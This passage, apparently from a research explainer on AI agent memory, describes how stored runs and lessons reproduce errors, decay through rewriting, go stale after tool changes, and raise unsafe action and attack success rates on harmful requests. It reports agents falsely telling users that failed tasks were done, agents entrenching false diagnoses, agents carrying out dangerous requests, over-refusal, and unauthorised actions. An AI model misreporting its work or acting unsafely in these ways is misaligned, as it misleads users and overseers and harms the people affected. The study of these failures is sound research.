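4. A week later, a model summarises recent successes, including the blender run, and writes "For damage claims, confirm the order and pay immediately."

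The model that wrote the second lesson was not given the first lesson, but it was given a run that the first lesson had shaped. The original kettle run was correct, and the error began when it was summarized too broadly. Repeated rewriting can also damage memory in other ways, even when every input is correct.

Deleting the first lesson doesn't remove the runs that agents produced while following it, or any lessons that models have already drawn from those runs. Suppose the lesson was in the prompt for 100 requests and the agent failed 70 of them, as in the illustration. The filter would have admitted 27 successes and 21 failures, and after the deletion the store would still hold those 21 failed runs, marked as successes.

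A log of retrieved items would identify those runs, but memory systems often don't follow such links. In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) corrected or deleted source items in six existing systems, and 70% to 94% of the affected derived items remained available to the agent. In *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran tests on shopping, travel and customer support. Deleting the retrieved memories and trying again fixed 34% of failures, but 43% of the repaired cases failed again when the agent reused the memory store.

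### When a model defends its own mistake

A lesson can also preserve an error that did not come from memory. Zhu and colleagues call this the self-confirmation trap. In their example, an airline doesn't accept travel certificates as payment for changes to a booking. The agent tries one, the system rejects it, and the agent concludes that it did the steps in the wrong order. The stored lesson then advises reordering the steps and trying the certificate again. *Honest Lying* (2026) describes similar false diagnoses, which agents stored, acted on and reinforced in later reflections despite evidence against them.

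Zhu and colleagues had people check lessons from retail tasks on which at least one attempt had failed. When the agent wrote lessons about its own runs and stored them directly, 22% of the lessons had this problem. The share was 16% with ReasoningBank's method. It was 5% when two different models attempted the task, a third wrote the lessons, and the first two reviewed them.

They also tested whether such lessons cause errors. They chose new retail tasks for which the program retrieved a lesson known to be wrong, then ran the tasks with the lesson unchanged, removed or corrected:

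| Lesson in the prompt | Runs that repeated the error | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 40% |
| Removed | 30% | 55% |
| Corrected | 20% | 65% |

Each row covers 60 runs. The wrong lesson clearly did harm, but the agent made the same error in 30% of runs without it. This makes it harder to identify errors reproduced through memory, because when a deleted mistake reappears in a new lesson, it may have come from an old run, or the model may have made it again on its own.

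### Keeping runs and discarding lessons

Wang and colleagues propose a memory design called Anti-Persistence. The program stores every training run, successful or not, with its outcome. When a new task arrives, it retrieves similar runs and can have a model write advice for that task alone. After the attempt, it stores the new run and discards the advice.

The program chooses among four modes:

- "None" puts the retrieved runs directly into the prompt.
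- "Imitation" has a model extract patterns of action from up to five successful runs, such as checking the policy before paying.
- "Strategic" has a model turn up to five successful runs into a plan with subgoals.
- "Corrective" has a model write rules about what to avoid, from up to five failed runs and, if available, one success for contrast.

To choose a mode, the program looks up as many as ten similar past tasks in a separate log of modes and outcomes. It gives each mode $\mu$ the score

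$$\hat r(\mu) + 0.5\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_\mu}}$$

where $\hat r(\mu)$ is the mode's average reward on those tasks, $N$ is the number of tasks found and $n_\mu$ is how many of them used the mode. The average gives more weight to similar and recent tasks. A success earns 1 point, less 0.05 if the program made an extra model call to write advice. The second term favours modes with little experience. Among ten similar tasks, a mode used twice gets a bonus of 0.54 and one used six times gets 0.31. The program also picks a mode at random 10% of the time, so a few early failures don't rule one out for good.

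The test used household tasks (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and science experiments (ScienceWorld). Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks, and the benchmark supplied the outcomes. It then attempted held-out tasks with its memory frozen. The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over the three benchmarks:

| Memory | Llama-4-Scout | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Gemma-4-31B | All |
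|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 44.5 | 53.4 | 40.6 |
| Stored runs | 35.6 | 59.6 | 65.2 | 53.5 |
| Stored lessons | 33.0 | 52.3 | 61.6 | 49.0 |
| Both | 25.3 | 55.1 | 67.6 | 49.3 |
| Anti-Persistence | 43.9 | 67.5 | 68.2 | 59.9 |

Anti-Persistence beat stored runs in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. Its lead over keeping both runs and lessons was close to zero with Gemma, the strongest of the three models when none had memory, and on ScienceWorld Gemma did better with both. Llama gained almost nothing from keeping both, perhaps because a weaker model writes worse lessons or has more trouble ignoring them.

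The design needed 9.3 model calls per task on average, compared with 9.5 for stored runs and 10.2 for stored lessons. A low count isn't always good. With both runs and lessons, Llama averaged 1.15 calls per science task and succeeded on only 7% of them, so it was probably giving up early.

Anti-Persistence differs from the other designs in several ways, including how it chooses a mode. Wang and colleagues therefore also compared two versions that wrote advice in the same way. One discarded it after the task and the other stored it for later tasks:

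| Model and benchmark | Advice discarded | Advice stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7 | 26.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 46.3 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0 | 92.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0 | 47.3 |

Storing the advice lowered success every time. On ALFWorld, Llama with stored advice did slightly worse than Llama with no memory. This is good evidence against keeping all such advice, but it doesn't show how much of the harm came from the agent reproducing its errors. A stored lesson can do harm the first time an agent reuses it if it is wrong, doesn't fit the task or distracts from better material.

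When GPT-5.5 screened new lessons on WebShop, an agent that relied on stored lessons improved from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the screened lessons to Anti-Persistence still lowered its success from 56.0% to 44.0%.

The size of the advantage is less certain than its direction. With Qwen, the published weighting of recent outcomes gave 54.0% on WebShop, but weighting all outcomes equally gave 48.7%, less than the 50.7% for plain stored runs. In every such comparison, the published setting did best on the held-out tasks, so the settings may suit these benchmarks unusually well.

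### How strong is the evidence for error reproduction?

Wang and colleagues examined whether bad lessons in an agent's memory lead to more bad lessons. They flagged a lesson if held-out runs that retrieved it had a success rate at least five percentage points lower than runs that didn't. In most of the six settings they examined, lessons written from runs with a flagged lesson in the prompt were flagged more often than lessons written from other runs. The largest difference, 55 percentage points, was for Llama on ALFWorld.

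Error reproduction would cause this pattern, but the pattern is only an association. Like $Q$, a lesson's record depends partly on how hard its tasks are. A new lesson drawn from hard tasks will probably be used on other hard tasks, so the old and new lessons may both have poor records even if they are sound. A flag could also be based on as few as three runs with the lesson. The comparison doesn't show that the two lessons contained the same mistake, and Wang and colleagues don't claim the effect is causal.

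Their one experiment with deliberately incorrect rules covers only the first step. On 30 AppWorld tasks, Qwen succeeded 40% of the time with correct rules, 20% with incorrect rules and 23% with no rules. Correct rules helped, but incorrect rules led to only about one fewer success than no rules.

A stronger test would track a known mistake. The shop could give one copy of its agent the false photo lesson and another copy no lesson, let both handle the same test requests, and have the same model write lessons from each set of runs. The lessons from the second copy's runs would show how often the model produces the false rule on its own. If the rule appeared more often in lessons from the first copy's runs, it must have been passed on through those runs.

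Anti-Persistence doesn't prevent this either, as its designers acknowledge. In the blender case, it would discard the advice to skip the photo but keep the run in which the agent paid without one. That run could serve as an example, or the "imitation" mode could turn it into the same bad advice again. Discarding lessons removes only one way for errors to return, so the shop would still need to check its runs.

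### Blind spots of a single model

If an agent repeatedly misses the same rule, the correct step may not appear in any of its runs, successful or failed. In *CONTRAMEM*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) use the term "blind-spot inheritance" for what follows, when memory drawn from one model's runs reproduces the gaps that caused its failures. Their system has several models attempt the same tasks and learns from their differences.

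A model compares the attempts and looks for the decision that separated success from failure. For example, when some agents guess at an unclear instruction and another asks the user first, the model writes a rule to ask before making changes. If every attempt failed, it may write warnings or advice on recovery, but not instructions for succeeding. A second step merges or narrows overlapping rules, and separate notes record how each tool behaves.

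Deng and colleagues tested this on GAIA2, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps. Each agent attempted 200 held-out tasks with no memory, with memory from its own runs, or with memory from GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro together. The success rates in per cent were:

| Agent | No memory | Own runs | Three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 27.5 | 50.5 | 61.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.0 | 51.0 | 52.5 |
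| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23.0 | 40.0 | 52.5 |
| Average | 26.2 | 47.2 | 55.3 |

Most of the gain came from an agent's own runs, so these agents' memory was still useful even though blind spots limited what they learned. Adding other models' runs helped GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek much more than Claude, which gained only 1.5 points, or three tasks. Memory from the three models also raised the score of Qwen3.7 Plus from 18.5% to 35.5%, although it had contributed no runs.

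The three-model memory also held three times as many runs, so Deng and colleagues built another memory from three GPT-5.5 runs per task to separate variety from quantity. On three of the five groups of tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 68.3% of the time with memory from one of its own runs per task, 70.0% with three of its own runs and 77.5% with one run from each model. Adding runs from the same model produced two more successes in 120 tasks, and using different models produced another nine. This supports the claim, but nine tasks is a small margin, and the scores don't show whether the agent repeated its own old mistakes. The mixed memory may have helped because another model had solved tasks that GPT-5.5 couldn't.

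Three-model memory also did better on AppWorld, averaging 75.0% on the standard test tasks, compared with 63.3% for memory from an agent's own runs. That comparison didn't control for the number of runs.

Mixing models brought smaller gains in Zhu and colleagues' retail tests, where their full method scored 88.6% with different models and 87.1% with the best single model in every role. They warn that different models may share errors. For example, all of them could miss a rule that exists only in the shop's own policy. Runs from several models could help the refund agent if at least one model asks for the photo, but the shop would still need a person who knows the rule, or a program that checks for it, to tell which run was right.

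### Comparison with model collapse

Model collapse is a related problem in training. When developers repeatedly train a model on text or images that earlier versions generated, its output can become less accurate and less varied. The generated data changes the model's weights, whereas an agent's bad examples affect it only while they are in its prompt.

Filtering has similar limits in both cases. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained an image generator on its own output. A generator that started from 500 real pictures of digits produced clearer digits after 40 rounds when a filter removed poor images, but its output deteriorated badly without the filter. In their mathematical analysis of a simpler model, however, retraining eventually converged on whatever the filter treated as correct, including its errors. A stricter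 filter changed how fast retraining converged, but not the result.

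## Why performance falls as memory is updated

A memory built only from correct runs can still become less useful if a model rewrites it badly, if similar entries pile up, or if the tools, policies or customers change.

### Three causes in one shop

Lossy rewriting damages the text of the memory by dropping details. Suppose the store contains the lesson "Ask for a photo before refunding a damaged item that costs more than €50." A model merges it with a lesson about missing parcels and writes "Ask for a photo before any refund." The new lesson omits both conditions, so the agent asks for a photo even when the customer's parcel never arrived.

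Crowding leaves every entry intact but makes the right one harder to find. After a busy winter, the memory holds forty nearly identical runs about cracked kettles and one about a cracked replacement, where a supervisor had to approve the refund. When another replacement arrives cracked, the search returns four of the forty but not the run that included the approval.

Correct entries become outdated when the world changes. If the payment provider switches `issue_refund` from euros to cents, the kettle run still shows `issue_refund(4471, 38)`. An agent that copies this format to refund a €64 lamp pays the customer 64 cents, and the tool returns "accepted".

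Running the agent with an old copy of the store can help separate these causes. If the agent does better on today's requests with the old copy than with the current store, the updates caused the decline. If it fails with both on requests it used to handle with the old copy, something outside the store has probably changed.

### Correct solutions, worse results

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested consolidation, in which a model rewrites several runs or lessons into a shorter text. They supplied correct solutions, so errors in the source material could not explain a decline in performance. In each puzzle of their main test, ARC-AGI Stream, the agent sees pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and writes a program that applies it. Each rule combines one of six ways to select objects,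 such as "the largest", with one of seven operations, such as recolouring, so the researchers know exactly which puzzles belong together.

These are GPT-5.4's results on 33 puzzles over ten runs:

| Memory | Average success | Puzzles solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 |
| After one round of updates | 55.1% | 22 |
| After ten rounds | 38.5% | 20 |

The first row is somewhat inflated, because Zhang and colleagues chose puzzles that the agent had solved without memory in at least half of the runs. That selection doesn't explain the fall between the first and tenth rounds. It doesn't explain the last column either, since an agent that solves a puzzle half the time has only a one in a thousand chance of failing it ten times in a row. After the first round, 11 puzzles contributed nothing to the average, so the agent must have solved the other 22 about 83% of the time. Memory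 seems to have made some puzzles easier and others nearly impossible.

The paper is better known for a smaller test on 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had already solved. It reports the failure rate after consolidation as 54% in the abstract but 46% in the introduction.

In other environments, memory helped at first, but performance later fell. On ScienceWorld, scores peaked after about 20 updates and then declined, sometimes below the score without memory. On WebShop, an agent with AWM's workflows succeeded 64% of the time after learning from 8 runs but only 20% after 128, the same as without memory.

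For household tasks, GPT-5.4 wrote ten good memory items from 768 successful runs, and the much weaker GPT-5-nano then updated them 200 times. An agent built on Qwen3.5-27B succeeded on 41 of 48 test tasks with the original items, 22 with the final ones, and 19 without memory. In a similar experiment, a single update merged 50 items into one, and the same agent's successes dropped from 37 to 24.

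### What the comparisons isolate

Zhang and colleagues compared memories that a model had built from the same solutions in different ways. GPT-5.4 solved an average of 70.0% of the 19 puzzles over ten runs when it read all the solutions at once, and 55.8% when it updated the memory after each puzzle. On the household tasks, repeated updates lowered scores by 17 to 38 percentage points compared with a single pass.

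The model also produced better memory when it summarised each type of household task separately than when it summarised them all together. Performance fell faster with repeated updates when the batches mixed tasks.

The most informative comparison restricts what each update may do. The table shows GPT-5.4's success on new puzzles after 400 updates, one puzzle at a time:

| What the model may do at each update | Success (%) |
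|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2 |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0 |
| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0 |
| Only add lessons, without seeing the old ones | 70.0 |
| No lessons, just the solved puzzles themselves | 76.6 |

Without memory, the agent solved 38.6% of the puzzles. Zhang and colleagues call rewriting lessons in place the most damaging step, but these figures only partly support that. Forbidding rewriting raised the score by seven points, which could be chance with 50 test puzzles. Also hiding the old lessons from the model raised it by another twenty. The old lessons seem to have biased the new ones. Hiding them didn't help when the model received eight puzzles at a time, and it left the memory store full of duplicates.

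Even the best lessons did worse than the solved puzzles, so the model lost some information the first time it summarised the puzzles. Performance fell less with larger batches. With 32 puzzles per update and rewriting allowed, the success rate was 59.0%.

Keeping the runs also worked well elsewhere. On the household tasks, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 51.6% of the time without memory, 91.1% with all the stored runs and 69.1% with AWM. Two other systems that keep rewriting their notes, ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet, reached 75.3% and 57.1%. But these "raw" runs were mostly summaries, which a model had written once for each run and never merged. The results are therefore better evidence for leaving each record unchanged than for storing word-for-word logs. Keeping all the runs was also not always best. On AppWorld, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 did better with ACE's notes (74%) than with all the runs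 (66%).

### How rewriting goes wrong

Performance falls partly because the model groups the wrong experiences together. After ten passes through the 19 puzzles, which covered all six ways of selecting objects, the only remaining strategy was to treat the largest object as a frame and hollow out whatever was inside. GPT-5.4 applied this to a puzzle whose rule was to delete every object of one colour, produced an empty grid and failed all ten tests. Without memory, it had passed all ten with a short program. When the model could choose between keeping examples and summarising them, it collected examples of all six types, but only after 568 puzzles.

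A rewrite can also drop the conditions under which a lesson applies. Household lessons about picking up and placing objects became so general that they misled the agent when it had to clean the object first. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related failure, in which a memory keeps a claim but loses the limits its source placed on using it. For example, if a supervisor once waived the photo for a regular customer's €200 refund, a careless rewrite could leave "Refunds up to €200 don't need a photo." The paper cites tests in which memories lost such limits with 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. In those tests, labelling each memory with its authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

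Finally, memory can fit a narrow series of tasks too closely. When Zhang and colleagues supplied puzzles of only one type, the agent kept solving exact repetitions but failed at simple variations. Repetition can also make a lesson too vague. One early strategy mentioned the "max size" of an object, but after 50 rewrites based on the same puzzle, it referred to the maximum of "a derived per-object numeric attribute", so the agent could no longer tell what to measure.

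### Newer models managing their own memory

Zhang and colleagues also let newer models manage their memory themselves. Each ran in OpenCode, a coding agent, and could inspect, revise and delete entries as it liked. The table shows the percentage of 50 test puzzles each model solved:

| Model | No memory | Highest score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
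| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

The highest of several scores is partly luck, so a later score will usually be lower even if memory does no harm. GPT-5.5 solved 39 puzzles without memory, 40 at its best and 34 at the end, a difference that chance could explain. The decline looks more convincing because all four models show it. Claude Sonnet 5 finished above its score without memory, so its memory was still worth having.

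Prompt length was not the main cause. Padding the prompt with unrelated puzzles to about 790,000 tokens lowered the scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 by less than four points. Improving the prompt's wording raised success with a damaged memory from 47.9% to 66.3%, but partly because the new wording told the agent to treat each strategy as a tentative hint.

### Can an agent keep every run?

Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the original runs as evidence and summarising them only selectively. But they don't consider this a permanent solution, because "raw histories grow unboundedly and resist compositional reuse". An agent can't easily combine parts of a thousand refund runs into a procedure for a new kind of request, so it will eventually need some abstraction.

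Zhang and colleagues put all memory entries into the prompt, so the prompt got longer with every new entry. An agent that retrieves only a few runs avoids that problem, but it still has to find the right ones as more runs are stored.

### Does crowding give an early warning?

If crowding causes the decline, entries should become more alike before the agent's success rate falls, and a shop could watch for this. Gupta, Choudhary and Upadhyay (2026), in *Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse*, tested the idea on 805 saved memory stores from 13 methods, which Zhang and colleagues had released. Their main measure was the average similarity of all pairs of entries. For $n$ entries with embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_n$, it is

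$$\rho = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

They chose this and 13 other measures before looking at the accuracy figures. For each series of saved stores, they then calculated how many tasks before the fall in accuracy each measure changed. The median lead for $\rho$ was zero, so it gave no warning. The distance from each entry to its nearest neighbour changed a median of 50 tasks before the fall, but this was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The evidence is thin because no measure had more than 18 usable series, and $\rho$ had seven.

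An average over all pairs can easily hide a local cluster. Suppose 40 of the shop's 200 entries are near-copies with a similarity of 0.95 to each other, and every other pair has a similarity of 0.40. Only 4% of all pairs are two near-copies, so $\rho$ is 0.42. Yet a search for a cracked kettle would return only near-copies.

In a looser analysis, Gupta and colleagues looked for changes before the first measurement after peak accuracy. Measures of local crowding changed 50 to 75 tasks before that measurement. But the number of entries also changed 50 tasks before it, and counting entries is much simpler.

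They then trained programs to predict decline from these measures and applied them to new runs of 5,000 crafting tasks. None of the stores with a size limit collapsed, but the programs raised false alarms in 56.9% of their judgements on them. The programs also detected only 18% of cases in which success had already fallen to zero. All of those cases came from an agent that put its entire, growing store into every prompt. The store reached 291,064 tokens, more than the 272,000 that the model could accept, so every request failed. A straight line through the first two measurements of the store's size would have predicted when this happened to within about 50 tasks.

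These long runs don't show that crowding is harmless. Each used a single order of tasks, and the agent that later failed had never solved more than 8% of its test tasks, so a gradual decline would have been hard to see. A shop should still track the length of its prompts and regularly retest a fixed set of requests, and shouldn't rely on a similarity score to detect problems.

Bad rewriting can also cause crowding. After the 200 household updates, 21 of the 38 items began with nearly the same advice about lighting objects with a desk lamp, which was relevant to only 8 of the 48 test tasks. Two other items were identical. The memory had also lost a useful tip, that the agent can cool an object without putting it inside the fridge.

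### When a tool changes without notice

Xu and colleagues tested agents with outdated experience, using a simulated calendar, task list and mail service. Each service had two versions that differed in one detail, such as whether an event's participants go in a field called `attendees` or `guests`. An agent completed one task, the service changed version, and the agent then received a similar task. The service still accepted requests in the old format and sent the usual reply, but it ignored the fields it no longer recognised, so an event could end up without participants.

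The success rates given earlier, 23% with outdated experience and 63% for newcomers, came from tests with incomplete documentation. With complete documentation, newcomers succeeded in 88% to 100% of tasks and agents with outdated experience in only 26% to 49%. Even when the tool's definition in the prompt listed the new field, about half of the runs by agents with outdated experience failed. In 347 of 348 failed runs, the agent told the user it had done the task. A model judge that accepts such a report would store the run in memory as a success.

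The agents failed mainly because they stopped checking the documentation. When only the documentation listed the correct fields, agents without experience always searched it before making a change. Experienced agents did so in at most 6% of runs, whether or not their experience was still valid. More experience made them less careful, and the share of runs that succeeded despite the change fell from 46% after one earlier task to 33% after three and 26% after ten.

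The form of the memory also made a difference. In these tests, the agent needed information from the earlier task, so it couldn't simply do without memory. The table shows success in per cent:

| Where the agent kept its experience | Tool unchanged | Tool changed |
|---|---|---|
| Full earlier conversation | 100 | 47 |
| Notes the agent had written | 99 | 72 |
| Three best-matching notes | 96 | 76 |
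| Reusable script with a note | 91 | 61 |

Agents given a full record performed best while the tool stayed the same and worst after it changed. This is a drawback of keeping complete runs, which otherwise protect against losing information when memory is rewritten. Agents given notes searched the documentation more often, perhaps because they had less to copy.

Xu and colleagues tried several remedies with the earlier conversation in the prompt:

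| Added to the prompt | Complete documentation | Incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46 | 23 |
| Notice that the service has changed | 50 | Not tested |
| General instruction to read the documentation | 29 | Not tested |
| The same instruction next to the request | 99 | 25 |
| Instruction to check the saved result | 91 | 69 |

Agents followed the general instruction at the start of the prompt during the earlier task, then treated what they had learned in that task as settled. Checking the saved result was the only remedy that worked well with both kinds of documentation, but it more than doubled the number of model calls. The check would also come too late for some refunds. An agent that pays 64 cents instead of €64 can notice the mistake and send the rest, but if the tool changed from cents to euros, the agent would pay €6,400 for the lamp before checking the result.

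Stored examples can encourage checking as well as discourage it. When the researchers replaced the agent's earlier task with one they had written that included a check of the result, success after the change rose from 46% to 88%. The agent copied the check along with the outdated call. So the shop could prefer runs in which the agent looks up the order again after paying.

These services were small, and each changed in only one way. The six models also differed greatly. In the tests with complete documentation and tool definitions that listed the fields, Qwen3.8-Flash checked its result and recovered every time, while MiniMax-M3 never checked and succeeded only 5% of the time.

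### A real software update

El Hattami, Chapados and Pal (2026), in *SKILL.nb*, tested memory across real versions of GitLab. Agents built their memory from 180 tasks on version 15. The researchers then froze that memory and had the agents attempt the same tasks on version 18, where pages and buttons had changed. These are the success rates on the new version, in per cent:

| Memory system | Started with empty memory | Started with memory from version 15 |
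|---|---|---|
| AWM | 48.9 | 34.4 |
| ReasoningBank | 50.0 | 38.9 |
| SKILL.nb | 61.1 | 61.7 |

The old entries often referred to buttons or page layouts that no longer existed. SKILL.nb stores checks to run before and after each step. If the old code for a step fails its check, the agent follows a written instruction instead. If that also fails, the agent works from a short description of what the step should achieve.

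The first two rows may overstate the harm from old entries. Agents that started with an empty memory could apparently add to it as they worked on the new version, while the old memory stayed frozen. Part of the gap could therefore come from the benefit of adding new entries, and the comparison did not include an agent without memory.

### Changing rules and regular checks

*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "schema drift" for interface changes that invalidate stored ways of calling a tool, and says that memory systems rarely track tool versions. A version label would indicate the switch from euros to cents if someone updated the label, but it wouldn't indicate a new refund policy.

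*Context2Agent Bench* (2026) tests agents on support tickets, including refunds, while company rules change. A change can give a rule a new value or a different responsible team, remove a clause, rename a label, or add a rule for a situation that had none. After each change, the benchmark scores tickets under changed, unchanged and new rules separately. A shop that lowered the photo limit to €30 could do the same, because an overall score might hide failures on the few refunds between €30 and €50.

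*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites tests in which stores that only add entries did worse than no memory once earlier facts had reversed, while withdrawing the contradicted entries maintained accuracy. Outdated runs can stay in the log, but they should stop appearing in prompts. Rules that delete runs based on use or success may act too slowly, since an outdated run can still be used often and produce refunds that look successful.

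A team could instead recheck entries on a schedule, but the right interval depends on how often things change. *ERRAND* (2026) simulated memory of tools that changed at different rates. A policy with fixed assumptions about how long entries stay valid scored 68.3% when changes were rare and 46.7% when they were ten times as frequent. A policy that estimated the rate of change from what it observed stayed between 66.5% and 69.7%. For the refund agent, this suggests rechecking examples that depend on the payment tool more often if that tool has changed recently, and rechecking examples for stable tools less often.

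## Unsafe behaviour learned from harmless tasks

A stored run can make an agent less safe even if it is correct and up to date. Runs of harmless tasks show an agent how to act but rarely when to refuse, because refusing a harmless task is almost always a mistake.

### Why successful runs encourage action

Suppose the refund agent's store holds 300 correct runs, all from honest customers, and nearly all of them end with `issue_refund`. A stranger who has found an order number writes that the lamp in order 5102 is broken and asks for the money on a different card. The search returns the lamp and kettle runs because their wording is similar. In both, the agent looks up the order, checks the policy and pays, so the stranger's request is matched with no example of a refusal. An admission filter wouldn't have kept these runs out of the store, because nothing is wrong with them.

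If the shop judges success by completed refunds or customer ratings, correct refusals may never enter the store, which makes the imbalance worse.

To measure the effect, researchers give agents harmful requests, with and without memory. For $N$ such requests, let $c_i$ be 1 if the agent completes harmful request $i$, and let $u_i$ be 1 if it carries out at least one action that breaks a safety rule along the way. The attack success rate and the unsafe action rate are then

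$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i \qquad\qquad \text{UAR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i$$

If the agent gives the stranger the owner's address and the payment tool then rejects the card, the run counts towards the unsafe action rate but not the attack success rate. The word "attack" can mislead, because in most of these tests a user asks for something harmful and nobody tampers with the memory.

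### Memory from web and household tasks

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, built memories from harmless tasks only. In one version, AWM extracted workflows from the 812 WebArena tasks before the safety test. In the other, ReasoningBank wrote strategies while the agent worked through 106 tasks on WebArena's imitation of Reddit. The agents then faced BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful browser tasks that include fraud and hacking. The table shows attack success rates in per cent:

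| Model | No memory | AWM | ReasoningBank | Longer instructions, no memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 50 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17 | 23 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 61 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 53 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 77 | 79 | 68 |

Claude's increase with AWM amounts to six requests, which could be chance. But the rate rose for all seven tested models on all three benchmarks, which is too consistent to be chance. On harmful household instructions, for example, AWM raised GPT-4o's rate from 21.2% to 29.0% and Claude's from 30.1% to 39.0%.

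The last column is a control for prompt length. Zhao and colleagues removed the memory and had GPT-4o pad the system instructions by the same number of tokens. The rates stayed close to those without memory, so a longer prompt alone doesn't explain the increase. In the household version, the padding repeated that the agent may attempt a task when objects it needs seem to be missing, which if anything should encourage it to act. Because the padding was presented as instructions, the control doesn't show whether any text presented as past experience would have the same effect as the memory.

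Retrieving more items made the agents less safe, even though each item was harmless by itself. GPT-4o's attack success rate on a web benchmark rose with the number of retrieved strategies, and in the household tests an agent built on Qwen3-14B did consistently worse with seven or nine items than with one or three. A shop that adds examples to make its agent better at refunds should therefore check how the agent handles fraudulent requests with the same number of examples.

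Three annotators read cases in which an agent had acted safely without memory and unsafely with it, to find out how harmless advice led to harm. In one case, the agent was asked to light a candle and put it in a cabinet. Its memory contained advice to identify and activate key components, such as lighting. The agent gave this advice as a reason to light the candle, then planned to shut it in the cabinet. In another case, the agent was asked to open a cabinet and break a window, and it applied general advice about carrying out steps in sequence.

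### When the memory contains refusals

A shop could also store cases in which the agent rightly refused. Zhao and colleagues tested this by adding 50 harmful tasks to the harmless ones the agent learned from. They controlled whether the memory from the harmful tasks contained only refusals, only completed runs, or both.

Completed harmful runs in memory raised the attack success rate further. Refusals kept it down, even when the memory also contained completed runs, but the agents then succeeded at fewer harmless tasks because of over-refusal, which means turning down requests they should accept. In the household tests, the memory containing both refusals and completed runs fell between the other two on both measures.

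The refund agent could retrieve its stored refusal of the stranger's request when someone who bought the lamp as a gift asks for a refund to the card that paid for it, because the two requests are worded similarly even though they need different answers. A refusal probably generalises better if the example shows the check behind it, which here found that the card didn't match the order. Zhao and colleagues didn't compare refusal examples that show such a check with ones that don't.

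Experience can also make agents more cautious without any stored refusals. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, and allowed them to rewrite the file that holds their core instructions. The researchers gave one agent's rewritten file to four models and tested them on 30 web pages with hidden malicious instructions. The attack success rate fell from 53% to 33% for Qwen3-32B and by 3 to 10 percentage points for the other three (one page is about 3 points). Of the 100 most popular posts on the site, 34 discussed safety awareness, so these agents had read many warnings, whereas a store of successful refunds contains almost none.

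### Skills that help with both kinds of request

The most detailed test uses written skills. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, paired each harmful request with a related harmless one and ran both with and without skills. A model had written the skills from successful harmless runs, and the agent received the three that best matched each request. The table gives averages over five models, in per cent, without and then with skills:

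| Benchmark | Harmless tasks solved | Unsafe action rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (SafeAgentBench) | 64.1 → 71.5 | 55.2 → 70.9 | 32.6 → 44.7 |
| Online tools (AgentHarm) | 64.6 → 75.4 | 24.7 → 30.9 | 10.3 → 12.7 |
| Computer use (LPS-Bench) | 32.3 → 45.0 | 49.5 → 58.5 | 33.0 → 37.0 |

Averaged across all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, success on harmless tasks and the unsafe action rate each rose by 10.3 percentage points. The unsafe action rate rose in every combination. In one household case, the agent was asked to microwave a mobile phone. It refused without skills, recognising the danger, but with skills it put the phone in the microwave and switched it on even though it had again recognised the danger.

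Skills that experts wrote without looking at any runs raised the unsafe action rate by 12.7 points, so the problem isn't limited to agents that learn from their own work. A shop that replaced its stored runs with a carefully written refund procedure would have the same problem.

On average, harmless skills raised the unsafe action rate only when they were relevant to the request. The rate averaged 53.4% with the best-matching skills, 43.4% with skills drawn at random from the same store, and 43.1% without skills. Random skills did raise the rate in the household tests, from 55.2% to 63.5%, perhaps because nearly all household skills share a few actions, such as finding and picking up objects. A refund agent is in a similar position, since almost all its runs use the same three tools.

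### Source runs compared with skills

Zhang and colleagues also replaced each retrieved skill with the run it came from, and tested skills with parts removed. They did this only for Qwen3-30B. These are its unsafe action rates in per cent:

| Text in the prompt | Household tasks | Online tools | Computer use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3 | 22.8 | 53.8 |
| Source run | 70.7 | 24.8 | 60.0 |
| Full skill | 86.7 | 30.7 | 66.2 |
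| Skill without its description | 78.7 | 35.6 | 64.6 |
| Skill without its steps | 67.3 | 16.8 | 58.5 |

Full skills led to more unsafe runs than the source runs on every benchmark, by 6 to 16 percentage points. Source runs led to about as many unsafe runs as no memory on the household tasks and online tools, and added four unsafe runs out of 65 on computer use. Most of the harm seems to come from the numbered steps, because removing them lowered the unsafe rate on every benchmark, while removing the description had mixed effects.

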